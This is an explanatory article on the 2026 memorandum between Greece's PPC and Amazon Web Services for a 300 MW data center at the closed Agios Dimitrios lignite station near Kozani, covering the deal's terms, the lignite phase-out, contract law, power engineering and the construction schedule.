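# The Amazon–PPC data center agreement in Western Macedonia, Greece

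## The companies, the lignite region and the plan before Amazon

In mid-September 2026, Public Power Corporation (PPC; in Greek, DEI), Greece's largest electricity company, announced a binding memorandum of understanding with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to the terms reproduced in Reporter.gr's *ΔΕΗ*, PPC would build a 300-megawatt data center at its closed Agios Dimitrios coal power station, near the city of Kozani. AWS would lease the data center for 15 years, install and run the computers, and buy renewable electricity from PPC. The companies also plan to explore expanding the site to 1 gigawatt, but by early December 2026 they had not signed the final contracts for the first phase.

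Kozani is in Western Macedonia, a region of northern Greece. It is easy to confuse the region with North Macedonia, the separate country across the border, especially because PPC does business in both. Denar's *PPC и Amazon Web Services ќе соработуваат на развој на центар*, a news report from North Macedonia, places the project in Greece and says PPC also trades electricity on the North Macedonian market through a company named EDS.

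### The utility and its prospective tenant

PPC was founded in 1950 and has been listed on the stock exchange since 2001. It generates electricity, runs the local distribution network throughout Greece and sells power to homes and businesses. It also has a large operation in Romania and newer renewable projects in Italy, Bulgaria and Croatia. CVC, a private equity firm that agreed to invest in PPC in 2026, puts the group's generating capacity at 12.4 gigawatts, of which 7.2 are renewable. The group says it has 8.5 million customers, in a release carried by Telecom Ramblings. A separate company, the Independent Power Transmission Operator (IPTO; in Greek, ADMIE), runs the high-voltage grid, to which a data center of this size has to connect.

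The Greek state owns about a third of PPC, although some press reports call it a state company. After PPC issued new shares in May 2026, the state held 11.58% directly and 21.82% through the Hellenic Corporation of Assets and Participations, a holding company it wholly owns. PPC's *Announcement* (2026) gives the total as 33.4%, down from 35.3% before the issue. The stock market valued PPC at €13.3 billion on 31 July 2026, according to PPC's *Shareholder Information* (2026).

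AWS, which has operated since 2006, rents out computing capacity, data storage and software over the internet, so customers such as banks and game studios don't need to own the machines they use. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία ΔΕΗ* (2026), AWS had sales of $128.7 billion and an operating profit of $45.6 billion in 2025. It groups its data centers into 39 geographic clusters called Regions.

AWS had a modest presence in Greece before the deal. Amazon (2026) lists a content-delivery site in Athens in 2020, an office in 2021, a dedicated network link for business customers in 2025 and a "Local Zone" in Athens from July 2026. In a Local Zone, AWS places some of its servers and storage in or near a large city and connects them to the nearest Regions. Local customers get faster responses and can keep data inside the country. Greek Reporter (2026) explains that it works in the background of banking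 apps, online shops, streaming and games.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the two sizes of a data center

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine produces or uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount produced or used in one hour at a rate of one megawatt. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a thousand megawatt-hours.

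Confusing capacity with annual output makes a solar farm look like a better match for a data center than it is. PPC's Phoebe solar plant in Western Macedonia has a capacity of 550 MW and an expected output of 880 GWh a year, according to Proto Thema's *PPC*. A data center that drew a constant 300 MW would use about 2,630 GWh a year. Phoebe would produce only about a third of that electricity, despite having a capacity nearly twice the data center's demand, because it generates nothing at night and seldom reaches full output by day.

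The 300 MW at Agios Dimitrios is the input power, the most that the whole site can draw at once. *На месте угольной электростанции в Греции построят дата-центр Amazon на 300 МВт* (2026), a Russian summary of the project's 737-page environmental study, describes 20 computer halls of 12 MW each, which makes 240 MW of IT power for servers, storage and network equipment. Cooling and other auxiliary systems account for the remaining 60 MW. Data center owners sometimes advertise input power and sometimes IT power, so a comparison that mixes the two can be off by a fifth or more.

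### How Greece gave up lignite

Lignite is a soft brown coal that holds so much water that it is rarely economical to transport far, so power companies burn it next to the mine. In Greece they did this mainly in Western Macedonia, where the mines and power stations directly or indirectly employed thousands of people. In the early 1990s lignite supplied almost 80% of the country's electricity. By 2024 its share was about 4%, according to figures from the Greek environmental organization PAKOE, quoted by Floudopoulos in *Ελλάδα*.

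In 2019, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced the decision to end lignite power. The main pressure came from the European Union's emissions trading system, which requires power stations to buy an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Allowances were cheap at first but had reached about €73 a tonne by May 2026, according to Newsit's *«Εκρηκτικό» φινάλε για τον εμβληματικό λιγνιτικό σταθμό του Αγ. Δημητρίου της ΔΕΗ*.

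PPC described the effect of carbon prices on lignite units in a June 2026 statement, carried in Proto Thema's *ΔΕΗ*. Greek units emit between 1.15 and 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At €80 a tonne, the cleanest of them therefore needs about €92 of allowances per megawatt-hour, while the average wholesale price of electricity was near €90. PPC's upper figure of €160 for the oldest units requires an allowance price of €100; at €80 it would be €128. At Newsit's allowance price of €73, the cleanest unit's allowances cost €84, slightly below the market price. That leaves only roughly €6 for mining, wages and maintenance, so PPC's conclusion still holds at the lower allowance price.

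Agios Dimitrios was the largest lignite complex in Greece. According to Flash.gr's *Τέλος εποχής για το μεγαλύτερο λιγνιτικό συγκρότημα της χώρας* (2026), its first two units started in 1984, three more followed in 1985, 1986 and 1997, and the five had a combined capacity of 1,595 MW. From 1993 the station also heated homes in Kozani through a network of hot-water pipes. This district heating was the reason for the plant's last extension, through the winter of 2025–26. PPC shut the station permanently on 15 May 2026, and unions held a three-hour stoppage and a protest at the gate that morning. In its last full year the station ran little but still emitted 2.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than any other power plant in Greece, according to Newsit.

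The one remaining lignite unit, Ptolemaida 5, is in the same region and has a capacity of about 660 MW. PPC planned it in 2007, began construction in 2015 and brought it into commercial operation in March 2023, more than three years after the government had decided to abandon lignite. It cost €1.5 billion. *Изстива последният комин на гръцки ТЕЦ*, a Bulgarian digest of an article in the Athens daily Kathimerini, gives these dates. In 2025 the unit produced 17.37% of what it could have produced at constant full output, according to PPC in Newsit's *ΔΕΗ*.

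PPC intends to stop burning lignite at Ptolemaida 5 at the end of 2026 and convert the unit to natural gas, but the 2026 energy crisis has made that date uncertain. Bankingnews' *Παράταση ζωής για την Πτολεμαΐδα 5* (2026) reported on 30 September that the Greek energy regulator was keeping the unit in reserve until March 2027. iEnergeia.gr's *Πτολεμαΐδα V* later reported that IPTO had asked for this in case the crisis disrupts fuel supplies, and that the unit was still running on lignite while PPC prepared the conversion.

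Some in Greek politics want the unit to keep burning lignite for much longer. Ta Nea's *Τσίπρας από Κοζάνη* (2026) reports that Alexis Tsipras, a former prime minister, rejected the conversion to gas and promised workers in the town of Ptolemaida in November that he would keep the unit as a lignite-fired reserve for as long as the energy crisis lasts. Kathimerini's article similarly argues that Greece is replacing its only domestic fuel with imported gas, much of it American, while Germany keeps lignite units until 2038. PPC replies that renewables, storage and cables to neighbouring countries now provide enough security. The unit's low output in 2025 is good evidence that it cannot compete in a normal year, but weaker evidence against keeping it as a reserve, since a plant that loses money in most hours can still be worth having for the few when gas fails to arrive. The outcome matters for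 the data center because PPC counts Ptolemaida 5, once converted to gas, among the site's future sources of power.

### From Spata to Agios Dimitrios

PPC entered the data center business late and on a small scale. In December 2024 it formed a joint venture with EDGNEX, the data center arm of the Dubai property group DAMAC, to build a data center at Spata, east of Athens. DAMAC took 55% and PPC 45%. The first phase was to have 12.5 MW of capacity and cost €150 million, with a possible doubling later, according to EDGNEX and PPC's *EDGNEX Data Centers by DAMAC and PPC Group announce new data center* (2024). That first phase would be about the size of one of the 20 halls now planned near Kozani.

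Less than four months later, in March 2025, PPC presented its annual results and announced plans for a 300 MW data center in its old lignite area, 24 times as large and with a possible expansion to 1 GW. Its chairman and chief executive, George Stassis, mentioned talks with potential partners. Balkan Green Energy News' *Greek PPC unveils EUR 5 billion plan for data centers* (2025) noted that new power plants in the region would supply the data center, so PPC would earn money from both the data center and the electricity it used.

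Stassis then presented the full regional plan, worth €5.75 billion, in Ptolemaida on 3 April 2025. The Reuters report, reprinted in Tank Terminals' *Greece's PPC to Invest $6.4 Billion* (2025), lists 2,130 MW of solar parks on former mines, 860 MW of energy storage, the gas conversion of Ptolemaida 5 and a hydrogen plant. The data center at Agios Dimitrios was the largest item, at €2.3 billion or 40% of the total, and PPC thought it could be running by 2027.

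That date was inconsistent with the rest of the plan. PPC would not start construction without a binding agreement with a customer, and Proto Thema, in its report on the presentation, expected reaching one to take a year or two. PPC later estimated that construction would take another two years. Counting from April 2025, these estimates put the earliest possible opening in spring 2028. The target has since moved to the end of 2028, and most of that delay was implicit in the plan from the beginning.

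The customer had to be a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta that runs cloud computing and AI systems on a very large scale and can use hundreds of megawatts of data center capacity by itself. Proto Thema reported in April 2025 that five or six hyperscalers, including Amazon, had approached PPC, but did not name a source.

The search took another seventeen months and involved governments. On 19 February 2026, Mitsotakis reportedly raised the project in New Delhi with Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. To Vima, which described the meeting, expected PPC and a hyperscaler to negotiate a joint venture next. On 23 April, PPC's management disclosed that it was in advanced discussions with two American technology companies. By late May, press reports described a lease instead. Euro2day's *Data Center* reported that PPC would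 keep full ownership of the site and lease it out long term. Naftemporiki's *New PPC data center in Kozani* also described an arrangement in which PPC would provide the land, buildings, energy infrastructure and long-term power, while the tenant would supply the computers.

Amazon could afford to build for itself, but a lease leaves the slow local work to the landlord. PPC already had the land, and by August 2026 it had preliminary approval for a permit and had applied for a grid connection, as InfoCom reports. Leasing also ties up less of Amazon's capital in buildings and transformers, leaving more for computers. According to Euro2day, the established European locations of London, Dublin, Frankfurt and Paris show signs of saturation, which pushes American companies to look further southeast. PPC gets rent over many years and a large, steady buyer for its electricity, without having to run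 technology it does not know. Dnews' *PPC’s Amazon Data-Center Deal Puts Greece’s Energy Transition to Work* stresses the landlord's risk, since a utility that put up a building of this size before finding a tenant could be left with it empty.

The electricity side of such a deal is normally a power purchase agreement (PPA), a contract to buy power for many years on agreed terms. The buyer knows roughly what it will pay, and the seller can show an assured income to the banks that finance a new wind or solar farm. Amazon was a large buyer of Greek renewable power well before it agreed to become PPC's tenant. By November 2024 it had signed four PPAs in Greece, two of them for a wind farm on Mount Vermio that lies partly in Western Macedonia, according to Proto Thema's *Amazon entering the renewable energy sector with large wind power projects* (2024). By February 2025 it had eight, for plants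 with a combined capacity of 657 MW, according to Proto Thema's *Amazon invests in three renewable energy projects in Greece* (2025).

PPC started preparing before any agreement was signed. In its *Market Consultation Invitation*, it asked manufacturers for information on critical electrical and mechanical equipment for a "Colocation Hybrid Data Centre". In a colocation data centre, the owner provides space, power and cooling, and the customer brings the computers. In June 2026 PPC was completing tenders for €100 million of equipment with long delivery times. To Vima's sources said PPC could use the same equipment in its renewable and network projects if no tenant came, which would limit the risk. In late May both Euro2day and Naftemporiki had expected PPC to choose a hyperscaler within three to six months, and PPC announced the memorandum with AWS in the fourth month.

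## What the memorandum commits the two companies to

PPC announced the memorandum on the evening of Thursday, 17 September 2026. Dnews puts the announcement on a Wednesday, but *Μνημόνιο Συνεργασίας με την Amazon Web Services υπογράφει η ΔΕΗ* (Karageorgou, 2026) is dated that Thursday. Neither company has published the memorandum or said which law governs it. The public knows its contents only from PPC's short announcement, which Newsbeast reprinted, and from what PPC's management has since told investors.

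### The announced terms

The central term is a 15-year lease, under which AWS would rent the finished data center from the date PPC completes construction. PPC would therefore have to spend money for about two years before receiving any rent, and any delay would postpone that income. If PPC meets its target of finishing at the end of 2028, the lease would run until late 2043. The Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, reporting on a November presentation by PPC's chief executive, George Stassis, describes 15 years as the initial term. This suggests an extension is possible, but PPC hasn't described any right to renew.

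The first phase consists of four identical buildings, so it is unclear what "completion" means. PPC's announcement treats the data center as a whole, with one completion date, but large data centers often open one building at a time. If AWS took over each building as PPC finished it, rent would begin earlier and PPC would have to borrow less to finish the others.

PPC provides the land, the buildings and the "supporting energy infrastructure", while AWS installs and operates the IT equipment. PPC doesn't say who pays for cooling, but its earlier market consultation was for a colocation data center, where the owner normally pays for it. Buildings and transformers last for decades, but cloud companies typically replace their servers after five or six years, so AWS would probably replace them about twice during the lease. If later servers needed more power per rack or a different kind of cooling,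 someone would have to pay to alter PPC's buildings.

The first phase is sized at 300 MW of input power. In the Greek text, the data center "has" this capacity. Capital's *PPC și Amazon pregătesc un centru de date în Grecia*, which quotes the release in Romanian, uses a verb closer to "aims at". The weaker Romanian wording is more accurate, since PPC can't promise 300 MW until IPTO agrees to connect the site.

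AWS would buy renewable electricity from PPC under long-term PPAs. PPC links this to Amazon's goal of net-zero carbon emissions across its operations by 2040, but doesn't say how much of the site's consumption the contracts would cover or which plants would supply the electricity. Naftemporiki, describing PPC's plans in May, expected the power contracts to last more than ten years. A 12-year PPA, for example, would expire before the lease, and the two companies would then have to agree a new price.

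Finally, the companies intend to consider working together for several years on cloud and AI services to support PPC's digital transformation. AWS would be the supplier and PPC the customer, the reverse of their roles in the data center lease. Capital presents this cooperation as separate from the data center, and PPC's announcement does not make the lease depend on it.

The Greek text uses the present tense for the lease, the division of work and the power supply: AWS leases, PPC provides, AWS buys. For the expansion to 1 GW and the cloud services, the companies only "intend to explore" or "intend to examine the possibility", so either could drop the cloud cooperation without giving the other much reason to complain.

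### How the memorandum can be binding while its terms remain open

PPC states that the memorandum is binding, but also that the project and all commercial terms, explicitly including the ones above, depend on definitive agreements that the companies still have to negotiate and sign. Due diligence, a grid connection and approvals from the authorities are also required. These statements appear to contradict each other, since it is hard to see what the memorandum binds the companies to do if the rent, the length of the lease and the project itself are all still open.

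The usual reading is that the memorandum binds the two companies to negotiate within a framework they have already agreed. *Η ΔΕΗ υπογράφει Μνημόνιο Συνεργασίας με την Amazon Web Services* (Tsailari, 2026) reports PPC's opening description of the memorandum as setting the framework and basic terms, which fits this reading.

An American case, *Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association v. Tribune* (1987), shows how such a commitment works. In 1982 the newspaper publisher Tribune accepted a letter from Teachers, a pension provider, offering a 14-year loan of $76 million. The letter contained the words "binding agreement" but also made the loan contingent on final documents, much as PPC does with the data center. Interest rates then fell, and Tribune refused to complete the loan unless it could get a particular accounting treatment, a condition that was not in the letter. Judge Pierre Leval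 held that Tribune had broken its contract. Teachers had no guarantee of a final loan, because the two sides could have honestly failed to agree on the open points. But both had to negotiate those points in good faith, and neither could abandon the deal or insist on conditions that conflicted with the letter.

Under that model, AWS could not suddenly demand to own the buildings, nor could PPC offer a five-year lease. Either company could still refuse a rent it honestly thought was wrong, and the project would then end without a breach.

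A binding memorandum often imposes narrower duties on the parties from the day they sign it, such as keeping each other's information confidential or not negotiating with competitors for a fixed period. Courts can enforce these duties without knowing what the final deal would have been. They can't easily enforce a lease with no agreed rent, because they would have to set the rent themselves. A memorandum between two companies also can't oblige IPTO to grant a connection or an environmental authority to approve the project.

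The governing law matters because countries differ in how they treat a promise to negotiate. Under Articles 197 and 198 of the Greek Civil Code, anyone negotiating a contract must act in good faith, and a party that culpably causes damage during the talks owes compensation even if no contract follows. So if Greek law applies, PPC and AWS would owe each other good faith even without a memorandum. Article 166 covers a stronger instrument, the preliminary contract (*prosymfono*), in which the parties promise to conclude a specific later contract. If a preliminary contract fixes the essential terms, a Greek court can order a reluctant party to conclude the final one, and the judgment takes the place of that party's consent. PPC's memorandum doesn't look like a preliminary contract, since PPC describes every commercial term as still subject to negotiation. A rent formula in the unpublished text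 would strengthen the argument that it is one.

English law, a common choice in international business, offers less protection. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords refused to enforce a bare agreement to negotiate in good faith because it was too uncertain. The court accepted that a promise not to negotiate with anyone else could be enforceable if it lasted for a fixed period.

The possible compensation also differs between Greek and American courts. When negotiations fail, Greek courts usually limit it to what the injured party lost by relying on the talks. For PPC, that would include design costs and equipment bought for AWS, though the claim would shrink if PPC could use the equipment elsewhere, as it has reportedly planned to do. American courts can award much more. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene*, a dispute over a licence for a smallpox drug, Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2013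 that a company could recover the profit it expected from the final contract if the parties would have signed it had the other side not acted in bad faith. In 2015 the court upheld an award of $113 million plus interest. A similar claim by PPC would be based on 15 years of rent, which would give AWS a far stronger reason not to drop the project lightly.

Two of the narrower duties are partly visible in this deal. On 16 November, Stassis told analysts that confidentiality agreements prevented him from giving more detail, Newmoney reports. On the same call, he disclosed that AWS has first claim on the expansion until the end of May 2027. According to Newsbomb's *Γ. Στάσσης - ΔΕΗ* (2026), he said this priority came from the memorandum. PPC had not mentioned it in September, so the memorandum contains at least one right missing from the announcement and may contain others.

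PPC hasn't disclosed whether it may talk to other tenants about the first 300 MW. In April its management reported advanced discussions with two American technology companies, so a ban on such talks would protect AWS from a rival offer during the winter. According to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, Stassis said PPC has a commitment to Amazon "for now", but he was answering a question about the expansion, so the remark is weak evidence of exclusivity for the first phase.

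### The conditions still to meet

The conditions differ in how much freedom they leave the companies. If IPTO refused the connection, both could point to an outside decision. Due diligence, the investigation a party makes before committing itself, leaves more room for judgment. For a site like this, it would normally cover land ownership, contamination, permits, technical design and the other side's finances. PPC hasn't published a standard for passing it. If the memorandum lets AWS withdraw whenever the results don't satisfy it, AWS is fairly free to do so, limited mainly by its duty to act in good faith. If only a serious defect counts, AWS has much less freedom to withdraw.

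PPC is also keeping some flexibility. Stassis said in November that the company would move "step by step" and assess expected returns and risks before each stage, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos.

The table combines that newspaper's account with the permit details in InfoCom and a late-November report, Newmoney's *ΔΕΗ - Amazon* (2026).

| Condition | Who decides | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
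| Definitive agreements | PPC and AWS | Talks continue; PPC expects to finish in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Due diligence | PPC and AWS | In progress |
| Grid connection | IPTO | PPC has applied and expected final terms within weeks of mid-November |
| Official approvals | Greek authorities | PPC has preliminary approval for a permit; the environmental study is dated November 2026 |

### What the companies have not disclosed

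Dnews noted in September that PPC and Amazon had not disclosed the rent, the value and length of the PPAs, PPC's required investment, the financing or the expected contribution to PPC's EBITDA, a measure of operating profit. PPC had published its own estimates of the investment and the EBITDA in an August presentation, according to InfoCom. But those estimates predate PPC's announcement of AWS as the tenant and are forecasts rather than agreed terms.

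Inflation of 2% a year would cut the value of a fixed rent by about a quarter over 15 years, so PPC needs to know whether and how the rent will rise. It is also unclear whether AWS would pay for the full 300 MW from the first day or only for the capacity it had begun to use.

The price of electricity could matter almost as much. If the site drew its full 300 MW all year, a difference of €10 per megawatt-hour would be worth about €26 million a year, or almost €400 million over the lease. That is an upper estimate, because the site won't always run at full load and the PPAs may not cover all its consumption. A high electricity price could make up for a low rent, so the rent alone, if it became public, would not show whether PPC had made a good deal.

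The companies have said nothing about exit rights. If AWS could leave a 15-year lease after ten years, PPC would be assured of only ten years' rent, and banks would take that into account when lending for construction. Banks would also want to know which Amazon company will sign the lease and whether the parent company will guarantee its payments. Having Amazon as the tenant generally reduces the risk of default, as Dnews argues, but PPC would have much less protection if a small local subsidiary signed the lease without a guarantee from the parent.

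There is also no public information about penalties for delay. A tenant with computers on order can lose a lot if the building isn't ready, so leases for unbuilt data centers commonly reduce the rent after a late delivery or let the tenant cancel after a final deadline. PPC would want an exception for delays outside its control, especially a late grid connection. AWS would have reason to resist, because PPC chose the site and is applying for the connection.

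### The negotiations since September

PPC gave its first detailed update on 16 November with its nine-month results, and Oikonomikos Tachydromos's copy of the results statement confirms the date. PPC said both companies were working to finalise the agreements while due diligence, the grid connection and the approvals went ahead, according to the full passage on the project published by iEnergeia.gr. It repeated the main terms from September but did not give a rent or a power price.

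Stassis told analysts on a call that day that he expected the final agreement for the 300 MW, along with related contracts and service agreements, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Newmoney. He said the talks were going smoothly and promised "very good news" about PPC's data center business in the coming months. iEnergeia.gr also described the discussions as positive and said they were proceeding on the basis of the memorandum.

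All of this comes from PPC, which has an interest in sounding confident. Its timetable is more useful than its optimism, because anyone can check at the end of March 2027 whether PPC has signed. Newmoney presents the September memorandum as an early success, since PPC had planned to secure a first agreement by the end of 2026. Whether PPC is ahead of schedule depends on whether the memorandum counts as an agreement, because the document that would oblige AWS to pay rent is now due after the end of 2026.

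This leaves PPC with a difficult choice about when to start building. Its August timetable had construction starting in 2026, but it had earlier said that it would not build without a binding agreement with a customer. Because the memorandum is binding, PPC could begin work and still say it had kept to that rule, but it would be building for a tenant that had not yet agreed to the rent. If it waits for the final lease, construction will start in 2027 at the earliest.

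On 20 November, four days after the call, President Donald Trump created new uncertainty by threatening a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a proposed data center in Finland and admitted that he had not discussed the idea with his own officials. Trump did not explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start.

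In late November, Newmoney reported no sign that the threat had been written into legislation or had affected the planned deal in Kozani. It also described the talks with AWS as going very well, but that assessment came from the call on 16 November, before Trump spoke, so it offers little evidence of how AWS has reacted.

The lease might offer AWS some protection, because Trump spoke of companies that build abroad, and PPC, a Greek company, would build and own the data center. A tax on American companies' foreign computing capacity could still apply to AWS, since it would own all the servers at the site. The companies had not signed a final lease by early December, so AWS can still wait to see what the administration proposes, or ask for a clause that lets it leave or renegotiate if American tax law changes.

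## The buildings, their power equipment and the construction schedule

The project's environmental study, by the consultancy Samaras & Associates, contains the most detailed description of what AWS would rent. Public consultation on the study opened on 11 November 2026, according to InfoCom's *Σε διαβούλευση η ΜΠΕ για το κέντρο δεδομένων 300 MW της ΔΕΗ* (2026). PPC would build on about 45 hectares of the power station's former lignite storage yard.

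Each of the four identical buildings is 11 metres high and contains five data halls, the large rooms that hold the computers. Each of the 20 halls has 12 MW of IT power, which gives 60 MW per building and 240 MW in total. Newmoney reports that the buildings have 77,360 square metres of floor space. With the outdoor equipment, they would cover 111,640 square metres, about a quarter of the plot, which leaves room for later buildings.

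The servers in each hall stand in racks, which are cabinets roughly the size of a tall refrigerator. In a February 2026 request for information to equipment manufacturers, PPC assumed 105 kilowatts for a rack of AI servers and 20 kilowatts for a rack of ordinary cloud servers. A 12 MW hall could therefore power about 114 AI racks or 600 cloud racks. The 105-kilowatt figure may already be low for a building that opens in 2028 or later. Nvidia's racks of 72 AI processors draw about 120 kilowatts each, and in 2025 the company announced a future rack design that would draw about 600 kilowatts, so 20 of them would use a hall's entire supply.

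PPC has advertised a 300 MW data center since 2025, but has used the figure for both IT power and input power. The February document describes 300 MW of IT power in four buildings of about 75 MW, each with three AI halls of 15–17 MW and three cloud halls of 8–9 MW. In the November study, 300 MW is the input power, and the IT power is a fifth lower than in February. PPC's August presentation, which InfoCom described in September, lists four units of 75 MW. This could fit either design, since the 75 MW could be IT power or input power.

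### From the transformers to the racks

Electricity would arrive from IPTO's neighbouring substation at 400 kilovolts (kV), which is too high for any equipment inside the buildings. Two large transformers would reduce the voltage to 33 kV, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos (OT).

OT's *PPC's Kozani Data Center Plans Move Ahead* (2026) lists "2×340/33/33 kV" transformers. Greece has no 340 kV grid, so the 340 is probably each transformer's capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit roughly equal to a megawatt for a load like this one. If so, either transformer could supply the whole site while the other was out of service. This matches the February document, where PPC specifies a "2N" supply, meaning twice the equipment the load needs.

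PPC would run 33 kV cables from the transformers to form underground rings, with the cables encased in concrete and laid along separate routes. Power can reach any point on a ring from two directions, so technicians can isolate a damaged section and still supply the rest. Outdoor containers along each ring would house the switches and a smaller transformer that lowers the voltage to 400 volts, about what an ordinary factory or shop receives.

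A second type of container holds the main switchboard, lithium batteries and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). PPC asked for a type of UPS that continuously converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and back. The batteries connect at the direct-current stage, so they take over without a gap when the grid fails. Cables run from the UPS into the building and along the rows of racks.

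PPC plans to spread the load over several of these power blocks, each running below its limit, rather than give every block an idle spare. For example, if four blocks share a load that three could carry, each runs at 75% of its capacity, and if one fails, the other three rise to 100%. This "distributed redundancy" needs less spare equipment than full duplication, but the operators have to keep each block's load within its share.

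All these details come from the February document and may change. In another request for information in late June, PPC told manufacturers that it and its consultants were still developing the final power layout.

### Diesel generators and Tier III

The batteries last only minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The environmental study provides for 144 generators, 12 of them spares, with enough fuel for up to 24 hours. OT's equipment list from May includes 3 MVA generators, a size that typically delivers about 2.4 MW. If PPC uses that size throughout, the 132 working sets would supply about 317 MW, slightly more than the site's maximum draw and so enough to keep every server running through a blackout. At full load they would burn roughly 1.8 million litres of diesel a day.

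Operators usually test each generator of this kind about once a month for an hour or less, and once a year for longer. In a year without a serious grid failure, each generator runs for perhaps only 10 to 30 hours. But testing 144 generators monthly would mean an average of about seven starts every working day, so people nearby might regularly hear a diesel engine.

PPC intends the site to follow Tier III, the third of four levels in a classification by the Uptime Institute, an American company that certifies data centers. The operator of a Tier III site can take any single piece of power or cooling equipment, or any one cable route, out of service for planned maintenance without switching off the computers. A Tier III site may also survive an unplanned failure of a single component, but only Tier IV requires protection against any such failure.

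The Uptime Institute's Tier III standard describes how a site is laid out, not how often it will fail. The institute has dropped availability figures from the standard, though sales material often equates Tier III with 99.982% availability, or about 1.6 hours of downtime a year. The standard requires 12 hours of fuel, and PPC plans for 24. PPC hasn't promised certification. It wrote of "Tier III intent" in February, and its August presentation described the design as adaptable to Tier III. AWS may not need the certificate, since large cloud companies tend to apply their own engineering rules.

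### Power usage effectiveness and the annual consumption

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, a data center uses half a kilowatt-hour on overhead such as cooling, lighting, and losses in transformers and batteries for every kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses. The industry average in the Uptime Institute's surveys has been a little under 1.6 for years, while Amazon reported an average of 1.15 for its own data centers in 2024.

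Three different values are in circulation for the Kozani site:

- Dividing the maximum input power by the IT power gives 300 ÷ 240 = 1.25.
- The study's figures for a whole year give 2,327,580 MWh ÷ 2,102,400 MWh = 1.107.
- PPC's August presentation has 1.2.

The PUE of 1.25 describes the site at peak demand, while 1.107 is the study's forecast for a whole year. PPC has to size the transformers and cables for a very hot afternoon when every server is busy and the cooling is working at its hardest. Cooling and other auxiliary systems could then draw 60 MW. Over the year, the study's forecast for them is 225,180 MWh, an average of about 26 MW. Kozani is some 700 metres above sea level and has cold winters, so for much of the year outside air can remove the heat with little additional cooling. PUE is properly an annual measure. The 1.25 figure is useful for planning the grid connection but would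 overstate the electricity bill.

The origin of the August value of 1.2 is less clear. PPC may have chosen it as a cautious round number or calculated it for the earlier design, in which conventional chillers cooled the cloud halls. With the same IT load, a PUE of 1.2 would bring electricity use to about 2.52 million MWh a year, about 195,000 MWh more than the study forecasts. The lower value is a calculation for a building that doesn't exist yet, and only measurements after it opens can confirm it.

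The annual total can be checked from the IT load. IT equipment drawing 240 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 2,102,400 MWh. Newmoney puts the IT share of consumption at 90.3%, so the whole site would use about 2.33 million MWh, or 2.33 terawatt-hours (TWh). This is 11% less than a constant draw of 300 MW would consume. According to the study, as reported by OT, the site would account for about 3% of Greece's peak demand but 4–5% of its annual net demand. The annual share is higher because the site would keep drawing power at night and in mild weather, when other customers use less.

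The calculation assumes that every server runs at full load all year, which is unlikely. Tenants fill a new data center over months or years, keep some capacity in reserve and have periods of low demand. At an average IT load of 70%, consumption would fall to about 1.63 TWh if the PUE stayed the same. Actual consumption would be slightly higher, because some of the losses don't shrink with the load. The 2.33 TWh figure is therefore best treated as close to the maximum for the first phase.

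### What AWS could run there

PPC has designed the site for both AI and ordinary cloud computing. The cooling design in the study suggests a greater focus on AI, because liquid would handle 60–90% of the cooling load. Ordinary cloud servers rarely need liquid cooling, and in PPC's February design the cloud halls were cooled only by air.

AI training, in which thousands of processors work together for weeks to produce a model, suits a remote site in most respects. The processors have to be close to each other, but they don't have to be close to users, because nobody is waiting for an instant answer. The site is small for training the largest models, though. Amazon plans about 2.2 GW at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, roughly seven times the first phase at Kozani. The Kozani site could train smaller models or further train existing ones. A site used only for training could manage with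 fewer backup generators, since a training run can restart from its last saved state after a power cut. PPC is planning backup for the full load, which makes more sense for services that customers use around the clock.

AI inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests, is probably the best match. It needs dense racks and reliable power, and a response that takes seconds to generate isn't noticeably slower if it travels a few hundred kilometres further.

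Ordinary cloud computing would be harder to offer from Kozani alone. AWS builds each Region from at least three Availability Zones, which are groups of data centers located far enough from each other that one fire or flood shouldn't disable two zones. The four buildings at Agios Dimitrios would share a plot and a substation, so they could form one zone at most, and AWS would need other sites to open a full Region in Greece. The Local Zone in Athens currently connects to the Region in Frankfurt, according to InfoCom.

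A signal's round trip takes about one millisecond per 100 kilometres of cable. Athens is about 300 kilometres from Kozani in a straight line and perhaps 450 along a realistic cable route, so the delay, or latency, would be around 5 milliseconds. It would be 1 or 2 milliseconds to Thessaloniki and roughly 25 to 35 to Frankfurt. These are estimates from distance, as nobody has published measurements from the site. Five milliseconds is acceptable for most websites and business software. For the most sensitive uses, such as real-time games, AWS has the Local Zone in Athens.

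Much less is public about the fibre-optic cables that would carry the data. PPC listed a fibre network among the site's advantages in April 2025, according to To Pontiki's *Ο Όμιλος ΔΕΗ μεταμορφώνει τη Δυτική Μακεδονία σε Powertech κέντρο* (2025), and Proto Thema (2025) made the same point about the region. PPC expects to earn money from connectivity as well as from rent and electricity, Naftemporiki reports. But PPC hasn't disclosed how many cable routes reach Agios Dimitrios, who owns them or how much they can carry. AWS would want at least two routes that don't share a trench, because a single excavator could otherwise cut off the whole site. IPTO's subsidiary Grid Telecom sells capacity on fibre running along high-voltage lines, so the lines that once carried the power station's output are a plausible route, though neither company has confirmed it.

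### Whether PPC can finish by the end of 2028

PPC has dropped its original target of 2027. At the shareholders' meeting in June 2026, Stassis said the first 300 MW would be in operation at the end of 2028, according to Euro2day's *Stassis*. PPC has kept to 2028 since then, but the start of construction has moved.

| Date of plan | Start of works | Target | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | After a hyperscaler commits | Ready in 2027 | To Pontiki |
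| May 2026 | By the end of 2026 | Complete and operating in 2028 | OT |
| August 2026 | During 2026 | Operating by the end of 2028 | InfoCom |
| November 2026 | Summer 2027 | Construction complete towards the end of 2028 | OT |

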